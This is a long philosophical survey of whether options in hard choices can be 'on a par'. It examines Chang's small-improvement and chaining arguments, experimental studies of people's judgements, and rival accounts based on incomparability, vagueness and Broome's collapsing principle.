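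### Would an omniscient judge still find the choice hard?

If ignorance makes the choice hard, someone who knows everything should find it easy. Chang reports that, according to believers in incomparability, even omniscience would not reveal how the options compare. A defender of parity can likewise say that an omniscient judge would see that neither career is better and that they are not equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit similarly thought that imprecision was part of what we would know "if we knew the full facts". *What if God makes hard choices?* explores what would follow for theology if even God faced such choices.

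The thought is appealing because we can imagine her finding out what she would earn, whom she would meet and how often she would play in public, and still not knowing which career to choose. But an epistemicist can say that she knows only what the careers would be like, and not how much each of those things matters. An omniscient judge would know that too, and when we imagine the judge still hesitating, we are assuming that there is nothing more to know. So the thought experiment helps us see what the two sides disagree about, but it doesn't give us an independent reason to side with Chang.

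### Do people make these judgements?

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) tested whether people without philosophical training respond to small improvements in the way the argument requires. They recruited participants online and asked 99 of them to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and another 97 to compare careers at two law firms. Participants could say that the first option was better, worse, or neither.

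Of the people comparing the law firms, 92 chose "neither". When one firm added two holidays, 78 of them preferred it and 9 still said "neither". In the other group, 42 people chose "neither" at first, and 33 of them still did after the legal career gained two holidays. The pattern was weaker when participants compared going out with friends to doing sports. About 60 per cent of those who had chosen "neither" stayed with it after one option gained a dollar.

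The argument also requires people to see the holidays as an improvement. Only 20 of the 33 said the legal career was better with the holidays than without. So about a fifth of the original 99 made all three judgements the argument relies on.

*How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (Reuter and Messerli, 2017), a follow-up study, asked 151 people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study when they could not say which of the two was better. One of the two was then discounted by 5 per cent. The middle columns below cover the people whom the discount did not sway. The last column comes from a separate group of 103 people, who answered only whether the discounted option was better than the same option at full price.

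| Choice | Still said "neither" after the discount | Of these, said the discount was an improvement | Said so in the separate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 38% | 6 of 21 | 85% |
| Events | 37% | 3 of 14 | 91% |
| Courses of study | 51% | 17 of 29 | 89% |

The last column suggests that most people do think a discount is an improvement when they consider it alone. Those who had already said "neither" twice may have been repeating themselves, or may have thought the discount too small to matter. The results for drinks seem to count against Chang's coffee example, but in that example the tea tastes better, and a discount doesn't change how a drink tastes.

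Messerli and Reuter suggest that their results refute Regan. That seems too strong, because Regan's claim is about how the options compare, not about what people say. Messerli and Reuter consider the possibility that participants were unsure of their own preferences, but find it implausible that most would still be unsure after the extra holidays. The lentil example shows why it isn't implausible, since a small addition won't remove the doubt of someone who is very unsure. Participants also couldn't answer "I can't tell", so anyone who was unsure would probably have chosen "neither". The follow-up has the same problem, because its instructions asked people to name options for which they "could not tell" which was better, and an epistemicist would say that this is exactly the right description of a hard choice.

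## Why think such options are comparable at all?

Suppose the small-improvement argument works for Mozart and Michelangelo, so that neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Raz would conclude that they are incomparable. Chang objects that this assumes two things are comparable only if one is better or they are equally good. But this objection doesn't show that the two artists are comparable. Chang uses the chaining argument to argue that they are.

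### From a bad sculptor to Michelangelo

The argument begins by comparing Mozart with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. Mozart is plainly more creative, so the two are comparable even though one composes music and the other sculpts. This is a nominal-notable comparison, like the one between a lifelong goal and a lukewarm cup of coffee.

Next, Chang imagines a sculptor who is just like Michelangelo except that he is slightly worse in one respect that matters to creativity. Another sculptor is slightly worse again, and so on down to Talentlessi. A bad sculptor is usually bad in several ways, so the respect may have to vary along the series. But *Value Relations* (Rabinowicz 2008) makes clear that only one respect changes at each step.

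The argument depends on Chang's small-difference principle, which concerns two items that are comparable but very different in value. According to the principle, a small change to one of them in a single respect "cannot trigger incomparability where before there was comparability". Starting from the bottom of the series, the argument runs as follows:

1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is more creative.
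2. A series of sculptors connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only by a small change in a single respect.
3. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
4. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
5. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
6. So they are comparable in some fourth way.

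Step 3 requires only that each sculptor is still comparable with Mozart, not that the sculptors become steadily more creative. Chang allows that a small loss in one respect can make something better overall, as when a life with slightly less pleasure is better balanced.

The argument also does not assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, the series would be unnecessary, because Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi and Talentlessi with Michelangelo. But no one who believes in incomparability would accept transitivity. For almost any two things, we can think of a third that is worse than both, so transitivity would make almost everything comparable. Chang needs a premise that her opponents might accept, and the small-difference principle looks much more modest.

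It is certainly hard to believe that a career in hang gliding and one in corporate law could stop being comparable because of a tiny change to one of them. Chang adds that if the careers are comparable, there is an evaluative difference between them, even if that difference is zero, and she asks how such a small change could leave no difference at all. This mostly repeats the intuition, since anyone who rejects the principle thinks that a small change can have this effect.

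### Cases the principle does not cover

The principle has clear exceptions, and Chang restricts it to deal with them. Many economists since the 1930s have held that we can't compare one person's well-being with another's. They can still compare some states of affairs by the Pareto rule, on which one state is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Unless everyone is equally well off in both states, the rule treats all other pairs as incomparable. Chang gives an example with two people:

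- In the first state, your well-being is 10 and mine is 9.
- In the second state, yours is 9 and mine is 10, so the two states are incomparable.
- If your well-being in the second state rises to 10, the second state becomes better than the first.

One small change has made an incomparable pair comparable. According to Chang, this can happen because a rule determines which states are comparable. She therefore applies the principle only where we compare things by weighing one consideration against another, such as one job's high salary against another's pleasant surroundings. Where such weighing is impossible, she accepts that options may be truly incomparable.

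This restriction makes the principle more plausible, but it also makes it harder to know when the principle applies. Chang admits that balancing is especially difficult in hard cases. She replies that no general rule seems to make the items in these cases incomparable, and that we have to examine each case separately. Someone who believes in incomparability can agree that there is no such rule and still think that we can balance originality against technical skill when one artist is far better, but not when both are great.

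Chang also has to show that a suitable series exists. Suppose we compare a hang gliding career with a legal career that pays $82,000, and raise the legal salary in small steps to $515,600. The lawyer might now belong to the upper class, which she could not do on her original salary. The better-paid career may be better than hang gliding because of this new value, so we learn little about the original career from the comparison.

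We could avoid this problem by giving the earlier careers in the series a small amount of the new value. We could also improve the legal career while making the hang gliding career worse, so that neither has to change as much. In any case, Chang needs only one series that introduces no new value, and the series of sculptors seems to qualify.

### Easy trade-offs and hard ones

A different objection is that the first comparison in the series is easy for a reason that doesn't apply to the last. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, makes this point with two careers. The first has average pay and a very pleasant working environment, and Boot scores it 5 for salary and 10 for environment. The second has an average environment and a salary that rises in small steps.

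| Salary of the second career | Its environment | How it compares with the first career |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Worse pay and a worse environment |
| 5 | 5 | The same pay and a worse environment |
| A few cents above 5 | 5 | Negligibly better pay and a worse environment |
| 10 | 5 | Much better pay and a worse environment |

We can tell that the second career is worse in the first three rows without deciding how much salary matters compared with environment. In the third row, we can ignore the few cents. Only the last row requires a real trade-off, and Chang and Raz disagree about whether such a trade-off is possible. Boot therefore thinks it is a fallacy to infer from the earlier rows that the careers in the last row are comparable. The Talentlessi example may have the same problem, since nothing in it shows that he is better than Mozart in any respect.

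In response, Chang could start from an easy case that does involve a trade-off. Suppose one job pays a fifth more than another, but its manager humiliates the staff every day. Most people would say the higher-paying job is worse, though they wouldn't call the extra money negligible.

Boot anticipates a response of this kind and doubts that it would be irrational to choose the better-paid job. If either choice is rational, that may be a sign that the jobs are incomparable. Boot also suggests that the difference in pay may be insignificant relative to the much larger difference in environment. But to say this, we have to weigh the importance of the money against that of the environment. So Boot seems to concede that we can weigh very different considerations against each other when one is much more important than the other.

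Believers in incomparability can accept this. Boot quotes an example Regan uses to explain Raz's view. A highly successful life of one kind may be better than a modestly successful life of another kind, even if modestly successful lives of the two kinds are incomparable. If we make the first life less successful in small steps, comparability has to end somewhere, but it is more natural to say that there is no exact point where it ends than that one particular step ends it.

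Boot also objects that reason requires one choice at the start of the series but permits either at the end, which some philosophers regard as a sign of incomparability. But a defender of parity would expect the same change, so it doesn't favour either view.

### Is the argument a sorites?

A sorites is an argument that goes wrong by taking many small steps with a vague word. The name comes from the Greek for "heap", because the original version removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time and concludes that a single grain is still a heap. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) gives an example about money. Someone with one pound is not rich, and one more pound cannot make someone rich who wasn't already. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that someone with a million pounds is not rich.

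Chang acknowledges that the chaining argument has the same form, but points out that some arguments of this form are good. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number gives another natural number, so repeatedly adding one to zero always gives a natural number. The difference is that "natural number" is precise and "rich" is vague. Elson argues that the chaining argument fails whether "comparable with Mozart" is vague or precise.

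Suppose first that the boundary between being worse and being incomparable is vague. Elson describes a view on which Talentlessi is definitely worse than Mozart and Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with him, but no exact point in the series separates the worse sculptors from the incomparable ones. On this view, it would still seem absurd that one small improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, just as it seems absurd that one pound could make someone rich. So the small-difference principle would be just as tempting if Mozart and Michelangelo were incomparable. Rabinowicz raised much the same worry in a 2008 note but did not pursue it.

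If "comparable with Mozart" is precise, one particular improvement makes a sculptor incomparable with him. The small-difference principle rules this out. Elson objects that people who believe in such a sharp boundary will think the principle begs the question. Elson adds that once we have established the principle by other means, we no longer need the chaining argument to refute them.

This second half of Elson's dilemma seems less damaging. Most people, whatever their view of parity, will find it incredible that one slightly better statue could make the difference between comparable and incomparable. Elson may be right that the argument depends entirely on this principle, but that isn't a reason to doubt the principle. The problem for the argument is that believers in incomparability don't have to accept a sharp boundary and have no obvious reason to want one.

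### Chang's defence

Chang offers some reasons to think the argument is not a sorites. One is that vague adjectives such as "red" and "bald" apply in degrees, whereas two things are either comparable or not. She isn't sure this is decisive, and it doesn't seem to be. Originality and technical skill come in degrees, which may be enough to make it vague which sculptors are comparable with Mozart, even if comparability itself has no degrees.

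Her main argument is that pairs like Mozart and Michelangelo are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good". If all three relations definitely fail to hold between them, she argues, their comparability could be indeterminate only if a fourth relation might hold instead. But anyone who says a fourth relation might hold has already admitted that parity is possible.

As Elson points out, this does not rule out the view he describes, because on that view the borderline cases are sculptors further down the series, not Mozart and Michelangelo. It may be unclear whether those sculptors are worse than Mozart, so we can't assume that all three relations definitely fail in their case.

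In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang replies to Elson that "comparable" can't be vague unless one of the relations that make things comparable is vague too. She thinks Elson's objection depends on denying this. Her claim about vagueness is plausible, but Elson doesn't seem to need to deny it. If a sculptor is on the border between being worse than Mozart and being incomparable with him, then "worse than Mozart" is vague, which explains why "comparable with Mozart" is vague too.

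A defender of parity will probably want a vague boundary in the same place, because it would be odd if one small improvement took a sculptor from worse than Mozart to on a par with him. So both sides can agree that the first sculptors are definitely worse, that Michelangelo definitely isn't, and that there are unclear cases in between. They disagree about whether Michelangelo is on a par with Mozart or incomparable with him, and we can't tell which from the series.

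Elson doesn't claim to have proved that the chaining argument is a sorites. We know the argument about money goes wrong because someone with a million pounds is obviously rich, whereas it isn't obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. They may well be comparable, but someone who doubts it can explain why the chaining argument seems convincing without accepting its conclusion.

### How much incomparability would be left?

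Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also argues that the small-difference principle may beg the question, and that it severely limits how much incomparability there can be. According to Chang, Andersson's reason is that we can break every difference down into small differences in single respects. If so, a series like the one from Talentlessi to Michelangelo would connect any two items. Since most items are comparable with something bad enough, the principle would then make almost everything comparable.

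Chang replies that she meant the principle to apply only where we can balance the considerations and the small changes don't introduce a new value. She can't prove that it holds in such cases, so she asks readers to think of examples, and offers Mozart and Michelangelo as one. This restriction answers the charge that she has abolished incomparability. But it means that we have to decide whether we can balance the considerations in a hard case before we apply the principle, and someone who thinks we can't won't be persuaded.

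She also replies that incomparable items differ normatively, and that we can presumably break these differences down into small ones too. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier explanation of incomparability, on which incomparable items have no evaluative difference. She could say that they differ in their contributory values but have no overall difference. But if small differences in contributory values can add up to no overall difference, it is less clear why a single small change could never have this result.

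One can doubt the chaining argument without accepting Raz's view. Andersson (2017), in *How It All Relates*, concludes that hard cases involve neither parity nor incomparability. On this view, one of the usual three relations always holds, but sometimes we don't know which, and sometimes it is indeterminate which.

### Choosing between incomparable options

If the chaining argument doesn't rule out incomparability, it matters whether we can be justified in choosing between incomparable options. Chang's comparativism implies that we can't, while Raz leaves the choice between eligible options to the will. In a passage that Boot quotes, Raz adds that our choice may still be significant even though reason can't guide our action when options are incomparable. Someone choosing between careers in law and music can care a great deal about which she gets, even if she doesn't have stronger reasons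 for either one.

Chang claims that parity gives practical reason a "voice" in hard cases. Boot replies that the voice has nothing to add, because parity and incomparability have the same consequences for choice:

- Neither option is worse, so reason permits the person to choose either.
- Neither option is better, so reason doesn't require her to choose one of them.
- The options are not equally good, so she can't treat the choice as a matter of indifference.

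Boot argues that either way, the choice is arbitrary in the sense that it depends on the will. It is also not fully justified, because the reasons for the chosen option don't outweigh the reasons for the other.

In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, published three years before Boot's article, Chang distinguished three senses of "rationally permissible" and argued that parity has a practical role that incomparability cannot have. As Boot presents the argument, we may choose either of two equally good options regardless of our other choices. If the options are on a par, whether we may choose one can depend on what else we choose. If they are incomparable, there is no rational answer about what we may choose.

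Boot objects that Chang lists incomparability among the cases in which we may choose either option. Believers in incomparability also have the same reason as believers in parity to keep their choices consistent, since incomparable options can lead to the same troublesome sequences of choices. Chang had granted this in a footnote, but she regards the two as different puzzles. On her view, each choice that leads to the bad result is rationally permissible if the options are on a par, whereas there is no rational verdict on those choices if the options are incomparable.

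For someone who already accepts comparativism, parity explains how a person can be justified in choosing one career over another when neither is better and they are not equally good. Raz's view explains this without a fourth relation, by saying that an option's eligibility is enough to justify choosing it. So the fact that people seem justified in making such choices doesn't favour parity unless we have some other reason to reject Raz's view. Wanting our choices between careers to be justified is also not a reason to conclude that the careers are comparable.

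Boot also takes the shared practical consequences as evidence that parity is unfounded. That doesn't follow, because two different relations can permit the same choices, and the dispute about Mozart and Michelangelo is about how creative they are, not which of them to choose. Boot does show, however, that parity makes less difference to a person facing a hard choice than Chang suggests.

Boot thinks this matters more in politics than in personal life. Someone who becomes a clarinettist can see the choice as part of making herself the person she is. A government choosing between economic growth and the environment usually can't see its choice that way, because its citizens disagree and have no shared will to express. If the policies are on a par, a minister can tell the people who lose out that she weighed their interests against everyone else's and that neither policy was better, but she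 still can't tell them why she chose the one that was worse for them.

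## Could these be cases of vagueness instead?

Chang and Raz disagree about whether the legal and musical careers are comparable, but they agree that neither career is better and that the two are not equally good. Many philosophers reject this shared starting point. They think it is indeterminate which of the three usual relations holds between the careers, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. He is a borderline case, and counting his hairs wouldn't settle whether he is bald.

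Unlike epistemicists, people who hold this view think there is no hidden fact about how the careers compare. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, a chapter in a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Chang calls indeterminacy the least plausible explanation of hard cases, but accepts that most writers on the subject favour it.

### Making "better" precise

On one common theory of vagueness, a vague word has many "sharpenings", or admissible ways of making it precise. The cutoff for "bald" might be 5,000 hairs on one sharpening and 5,001 on another, but a man with a full head of hair is not bald on any of them. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate.

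For careers, a sharpening could be an exact set of weights. Suppose only pay and interest matter, and our idea of a good career allows pay to count for anything between 40 and 60 per cent of the total. The legal career scores 8 for pay and 4 for interest, and the musical career scores 4 and 8. A small rise takes the lawyer's pay score to 8.1.

| Weight given to pay | Musical career | Legal career | Better-paid legal career |
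|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.40 | 5.60 | 5.64 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.05 |
| 60% | 5.60 | 6.40 | 6.46 |

The better-paid legal career scores higher than the original one in every row, so it is definitely better. But both legal careers score lower than the musical career in the top row and higher in the bottom row, so it is indeterminate how either compares with it. The higher pay only lowers the weight at which law starts to score higher than music from 50 per cent to about 49.4 per cent. If the pay score rose above 10, the legal career would score higher on every weighting and would definitely be better.

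So sharpenings can explain, without adding a fourth relation, why small improvements don't settle hard cases. They also suggest where the small-improvement argument goes wrong. The original legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one only when pay counts for exactly 50 per cent, and on that weighting the better-paid legal career is better than the musical one. No sharpening therefore makes both of the argument's judgements about the musical career true. We may accept both because it is easy to confuse "neither is definitely better" with "definitely, neither is better".

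Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that this view explains most of the puzzling features of such cases, and that the burden of proof therefore shifts to its opponents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elson and Andersson both appeal to economy. They argue that we already accept that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness explains hard cases, we don't need incomparability or parity.

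Chang replies that the weights in such a table are not like cut-off points for baldness. People who disagree about how much equality matters to justice are defending rival views of what justice is. They give reasons, and each thinks the other is mistaken, whereas nobody argues that baldness really begins at 5,000 hairs. This is a good reason not to treat every disputed weighting as a sharpening. But a defender of vagueness can say that such reasons rule out some weightings, and that the remaining ones are the sharpenings. If several remain, the table still explains why neither career is definitely better.

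### Broome's collapsing argument

Perhaps some hard cases are vague and others are cases of parity. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1997 that this is impossible. His argument imagines a line of legal careers beside a fixed musical career, and runs roughly as follows:

1. The legal careers get better from one end of the line to the other. Those at the bottom are definitely worse than the musical career, and those at the top are definitely better.
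2. Suppose that in the middle there is a zone of several legal careers that are definitely neither better nor worse than the musical career.
3. "Better" is vague, so there is no sharp boundary at the top of this zone. Just above it are legal careers for which it is indeterminate whether they are better than the musical career.
4. These borderline careers are definitely not worse than the musical career, because they are better than careers that are already definitely not worse.
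5. If one thing is definitely not worse than another, and it is not definitely false that it is better, then it is definitely better.
6. So the borderline careers are definitely better than the musical career, which contradicts step 3.

Step 5 is the "collapsing principle". If it is true and "better" is vague, there can be no middle zone of legal careers that are neither better nor worse than the musical one. Broome allows for a single legal career that is exactly as good as the musical one, but several careers could not all equal it, since some of them are better than others. The only zone left is one where it is indeterminate whether the legal career is better and indeterminate whether it is worse. Broome calls this "soft" incommensurateness and the excluded kind "hard". The argument counts against Raz as well as Chang, because incomparable careers would also form a hard zone.

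In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), Broome uses colours to explain why the principle is appealing. Suppose a reddish orange is definitely not redder than a certain purplish red, and it is borderline whether the purplish red is redder than the orange. The purplish red then has an advantage in redness, and it seems odd that this advantage is not enough to make it redder.

### Counterexamples to the principle

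Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls the collapsing principle dubious and Broome's argument unconvincing. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, goes further, calling the principle "either false or empty". In an example that Broome recounts, Elson prefers large countries as holiday destinations, but size makes no further difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline.

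- Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. According to the principle, France is definitely better. It can only be better if it is large, so France is definitely large.
- France is definitely not better than China, but it is not definitely false that China is better than France. According to the principle, China is definitely better. It can only be better if France is not large, so France is definitely not large.

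The principle therefore leads to a contradiction when applied to an ordinary borderline case. If there were no borderline cases, the contradiction would not arise, but the principle would never apply.

Broome accepts the counterexample but points out that Elson's preference is contrived. On any sharpening, it sorts countries into just two levels, and Broome knows of no natural property that works like this. The example also contains no hard zone, because the only countries that are definitely neither better nor worse than France are equal to it in both size and goodness.

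In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) also reject parity, but they offer a counterexample to the collapsing principle that uses a more ordinary comparative, "heavier than". Sculptors are partway through soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and the statue is definitely not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together. Applied twice, the principle implies that the statue's weight lies strictly between the two. The statue would then include only some of the crown, which nobody believes.

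Broome could reply that "the statue" is vague here and "heavier" is not, and restrict the principle to vagueness in the comparative itself. Elson's example would still refute the restricted principle, because "better" is the vague term in that example.

Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, pointed out that a weaker principle survives Elson's example. It replaces "definitely better" with "definitely either better or equally good". France is at least as good as Ireland on every sharpening, so the example doesn't contradict the weaker principle. This principle still excludes a hard zone. If two legal careers are just above the zone, and one is better than the other, then on some sharpening neither is better than the musical career. Both would have to be exactly as good as the musical career, which is impossible because one legal career is better than the other.

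Broome doesn't rely on the weaker version because he finds nothing independently attractive about it. That seems right, since the original was appealing because an advantage seemed enough to make something better, and the weaker version no longer includes that idea.

A defender of parity can therefore accept that "better" is vague. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out parity and shows how a formal model can include both. Chang needs both if Michelangelo is on a par with Mozart but it is unclear whether some lesser sculptors are worse than Mozart.

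### What Broome still claims

In 2022 Broome claims only that the collapsing principle may hold in common cases, which would give some evidence against a hard zone. He adds an argument from gradation. As the lawyer's salary rises, the legal career seems to come closer to being better than the musical one, even before it is better. Vagueness can explain this, because each rise makes the legal career better on more of the sharpenings. But every legal career in a hard zone has the same status, because each is definitely neither better nor worse than the musical one.

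Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, because the gradation could come from something else, for example the size of the pay rise that would make the legal career better. A lawyer who needs another $1,000 is closer to having the better career than one who needs another $20,000, whether or not both careers are on a par with the musical one. Broome's main argument is that vagueness better explains sequences of choices in which someone ends up with a worse option than she could have had.

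Chang objects to the line of careers. Small changes can have the side effects that complicated her chaining argument, such as introducing a new value, so we can't assume that every career belongs to a steadily improving series. This limits what Broome can prove, because he needs a suitable series for every hard case, whereas she needs only one. But her own dollar-by-dollar argument uses the same line of legal careers, so she can hardly object to it here. It is better for her to reject the collapsing principle.

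### Settling a question by stipulation

Chang also argues directly against the vagueness view. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and that settles the question. Now suppose you can't decide between careers in investment banking and interior design, and you stipulate that banking is better. The question of how the two careers compare is still open. Chang calls what is left over "resolutional remainder", and argues that vagueness cannot explain it.

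The contrast is clearest when someone else's interests are at stake. Suppose a family court judge has to decide whether a child should live with her grandmother, who lives near the child's school and friends, or with her aunt, who lives far away but has two children of the same age. After hearing all the evidence, the judge finds neither home better. If the judge then announces that she will use "the better home" to mean the aunt's, she has not answered the question before the court.

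Critics of the argument, including Cristian Constantinescu and Robert Williams, suggest that what remains after a stipulation is only anxiety or regret about an important decision. Chang replies with the example of a teacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. If she arbitrarily picks Timmy's over Tommy's, the question of how beautiful they are stays open, even though hardly anything depends on it. Chang partly blames herself for the misunderstanding, because in 2002 she described what remains as "perplexity", when she meant that the question stays open however anyone feels about it.

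She also excludes reasons that have nothing to do with the comparison. The teacher might favour Timmy because Tommy won a prize last week, but this doesn't bear on which painting is more beautiful.

Chang accepts that evaluative words can be vague. If we add perfume to a pile of excrement one drop at a time, it will eventually stop smelling disgusting, and where we draw the line is arbitrary. She thinks vagueness is most plausible in cases like this, where we have to draw a line among very similar things. Comparing two very different careers doesn't seem to involve drawing such a line.

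### Weighty words

Constantinescu suggests that stipulation may fail in hard cases because they concern value, not because they aren't vague. Vague words like "cruel" support this suggestion. Suppose a law forbids cruel punishments, and a week in solitary confinement is a borderline case. "Cruel" is surely vague, since shortening the confinement a minute at a time would eventually produce a punishment that was plainly not cruel. Yet a judge who tossed a coin and declared the week "not cruel" would not have settled whether it was cruel.

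In reply, Chang asks why vagueness should behave differently when a word is evaluative. She also argues that if sharpening a word can't settle a hard case, vagueness doesn't help explain it.

The second reply seems hasty. In the career example, sharpenings explained why neither career is definitely better and why a small rise changes so little. That explanation works even if no one is allowed to settle the matter by choosing a weighting.

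Chang's request also has an answer. When we stipulate that Statham is bald, we give "bald" a more precise meaning, but we don't make him definitely bald in the old sense. We regard the question as closed because we had no particular interest in the old sense. The court does care whether the punishment is cruel in the sense intended in the law, so a new meaning doesn't help it. Similarly, the teacher's question about the finger paintings may be unimportant, but it was about beauty, and redefining "more beautiful" doesn't answer it.

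Broome gives a further reason not to settle hard cases arbitrarily. Chang assumes that it is always rational to resolve a vague case by stipulation. According to Broome, if what we ought to do depends only on which option is better, then vagueness about which is better makes it vague what we ought to do. If it is indeterminate both whether the aunt's home is better and whether it is worse, then neither choice is definitely permissible, so the judge is not clearly entitled to decide by stipulation.

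On the vagueness view, someone who thinks carefully and becomes a clarinettist has not done anything definitely permissible. Most of us would say that she was free to choose either career, and parity fits that judgement better.

Parity also offers a simple explanation of why stipulation fails. If the careers are on a par, it is false that banking is better, and calling it better doesn't make it so. But someone who thinks the careers are incomparable can give the same explanation, and so can an epistemicist who thinks interior design is better. So even if Chang's argument succeeds, it rules out only one rival to parity.

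### An argument from the way comparatives work

Dorr and colleagues think we should interpret hard cases as borderline cases because of how comparative words work in general. They defend what they call Comparability, the principle that if two things can each be assessed for some quality, one has at least as much of it as the other. This means that one of the usual three relations always holds between such things, so the principle excludes parity, even though Chang regards options on a par as comparable.

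Dorr and colleagues draw their evidence from ordinary inferences. If a friend tells you that the near flat isn't as good as the large one, you will conclude that the large one is better. If the flats are on a par, this conclusion is false although what your friend said is true. Yet the inference seems valid, as do similar ones with "beautiful", "interesting" and even made-up adjectives. If someone tells you that John isn't as "glof" as Mary, you can infer that Mary is more glof without knowing what the word means. Dorr and colleagues argue that the best explanation is that Comparability is part of the logic of comparatives, like the rule that "more than" is transitive.

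A defender of parity might explain the inference differently, by suggesting that when we say one flat isn't as good as another, we take for granted that one of the usual three relations holds. Dorr and colleagues test this with conditionals. Someone who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a garage" still takes for granted that Ryan has a Ferrari. But someone can say that Taylor will only get an A minus even if her paper is as good as Kyle's, without taking for granted that either paper is at least as good as the other. So the proposed assumption doesn't carry over into conditionals, as it should if the explanation were right.

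It also isn't enough to say that people generalise from the many cases in which one of the three relations holds. Most food isn't pecan pie, but nobody thinks that "this is food, so it isn't pecan pie" is a valid inference.

The evidence has weaknesses, however. Dorr and colleagues concede that the inference is less obviously valid when the negation is spelled out, as in "it is not the case that the near flat is as good as the large one, so the large one is better". They suggest that people hear the longer sentence as rejecting a remark rather than denying a fact. But the longer sentence may instead make it easier to notice another possibility. Dorr and colleagues also report that linguists usually assume Comparability without arguing for it, and they don't themselves claim that linguistic theories depend on it. Its popularity among linguists is therefore not much evidence against parity.

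Phrases that join two adjectives may be an exception. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* might be more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining. If so, neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Dorr and colleagues reply that such phrases are not genuine comparatives, because they break other rules of comparison too. Chang could suggest that "a better home" also combines several qualities. But if it worked like "edifying and entertaining", one flat could be better than another only by being better in every respect. Chang thinks a large advantage in one respect can outweigh a small disadvantage in another.

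Further arguments start from a principle that Dorr and colleagues call Strong Monotonicity, which says that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. This would be a problem for parity if two careers could be on a par when one was barely good and the other just fell short. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) defends the possibility of incomparability against these arguments. Someone who believes in parity could also reject the principle, arguing that a career can narrowly miss a standard without being worse than every career that meets it. That is easier to accept if the two careers have very different strengths.

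Chang can hold that words like "better" work the same way as other comparatives. She suggests that a bicycle and a length of timber might be on a par in bulkiness, although she regards this as controversial. But she can't grant that English has only three relations and claim that value has a fourth, because if Comparability is true, her description of parity never fits two options that can both be assessed. She has to say that the inference from "not as good" to "worse" is unreliable, and that we should trust judgements like the coffee drinker's instead.

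## Can parity be reduced to something more familiar?

Chang once compared parity to distance, to make a difference in value that favours neither option seem less strange. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, and we can say so without mentioning a direction. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that one career can be better than another because each has some degree of goodness, whereas neither city has a distance of its own that we could compare with the other's. We could compare how far north each city is, but then the difference has a direction again.

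Chang could say that the options differ in the quality of their value, not its amount. Carlson replies that if we can rank options by amount only when their value has the same quality, a difference in quality sounds more like incomparability than parity.

Several philosophers have therefore tried to describe parity in terms of notions we already understand, such as "better than" or permissible preference. Some hope to show that we don't need a fourth relation, while others want to make it clearer.

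### Mistakes in choice

Joshua Gert, in *Value and Parity* (2004), agrees with Chang that hard cases are not cases of ignorance or vagueness, and he doesn't assume that the options are incomparable. But he thinks he can explain these cases without adding a fourth relation to better, worse and equal. He starts from the idea of a mistaken choice. As Chang quotes him, "better" means something like "to be chosen, on pain of having made a mistake".

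On this approach, a preference can be required or merely permitted. Whether the legal and musical careers are equally good or on a par, it is no mistake to choose either. If they are equally good, any improvement to one would make it a mistake to choose the other. If they are on a par, it may still be no mistake to choose either after a small improvement to one.

In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang replies that Gert has explained parity away only in the sense that he has explained away all the other value relations, since he also defines "better" and "worse" in terms of which choices would be mistakes. Defining every colour by a wavelength of light would not show that red is a different sort of thing from blue. Chang's reply seems right, and it applies to any proposal that treats all four relations alike.

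Chang also doubts the definitions themselves. Stocker and others hold that we may settle for an option that is good enough. Chang doesn't share this view, but she doubts that we can refute it by defining "better". A more serious problem is that Gert's account of parity also seems to fit incomparable options. If reason doesn't determine which of two careers to choose, then choosing either is not a mistake, and a small pay rise need not change that. So someone who believes in incomparability could accept everything Gert says about the lawyer and the clarinettist.

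### Why intervals are not enough

Gert also proposed a model that gives each option an interval of numbers, which represents how strongly a person may rationally prefer it. Decision theorists usually represent how good an option is by a single number, which can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. On Gert's "Range Rule", one option is better than another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. If the intervals overlap, neither option is better and they are not equally good. Because two intervals can overlap in six ways, Gert thinks that hard cases are too varied for "parity" to name one useful relation.

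Chang shows that the Range Rule cannot be right, for two reasons:

- An option and its exact duplicate have the same interval. Identical intervals overlap, so the rule implies that the option and its duplicate are not equally good.
- Suppose the legal career has the interval 4 to 8 and the musical career 3 to 7. Any better legal career must have an interval that starts above 8. But that interval also lies above the musical career's, so every improvement to the legal career makes it better than the musical one. The rule leaves no room for the small improvements that it was supposed to allow.

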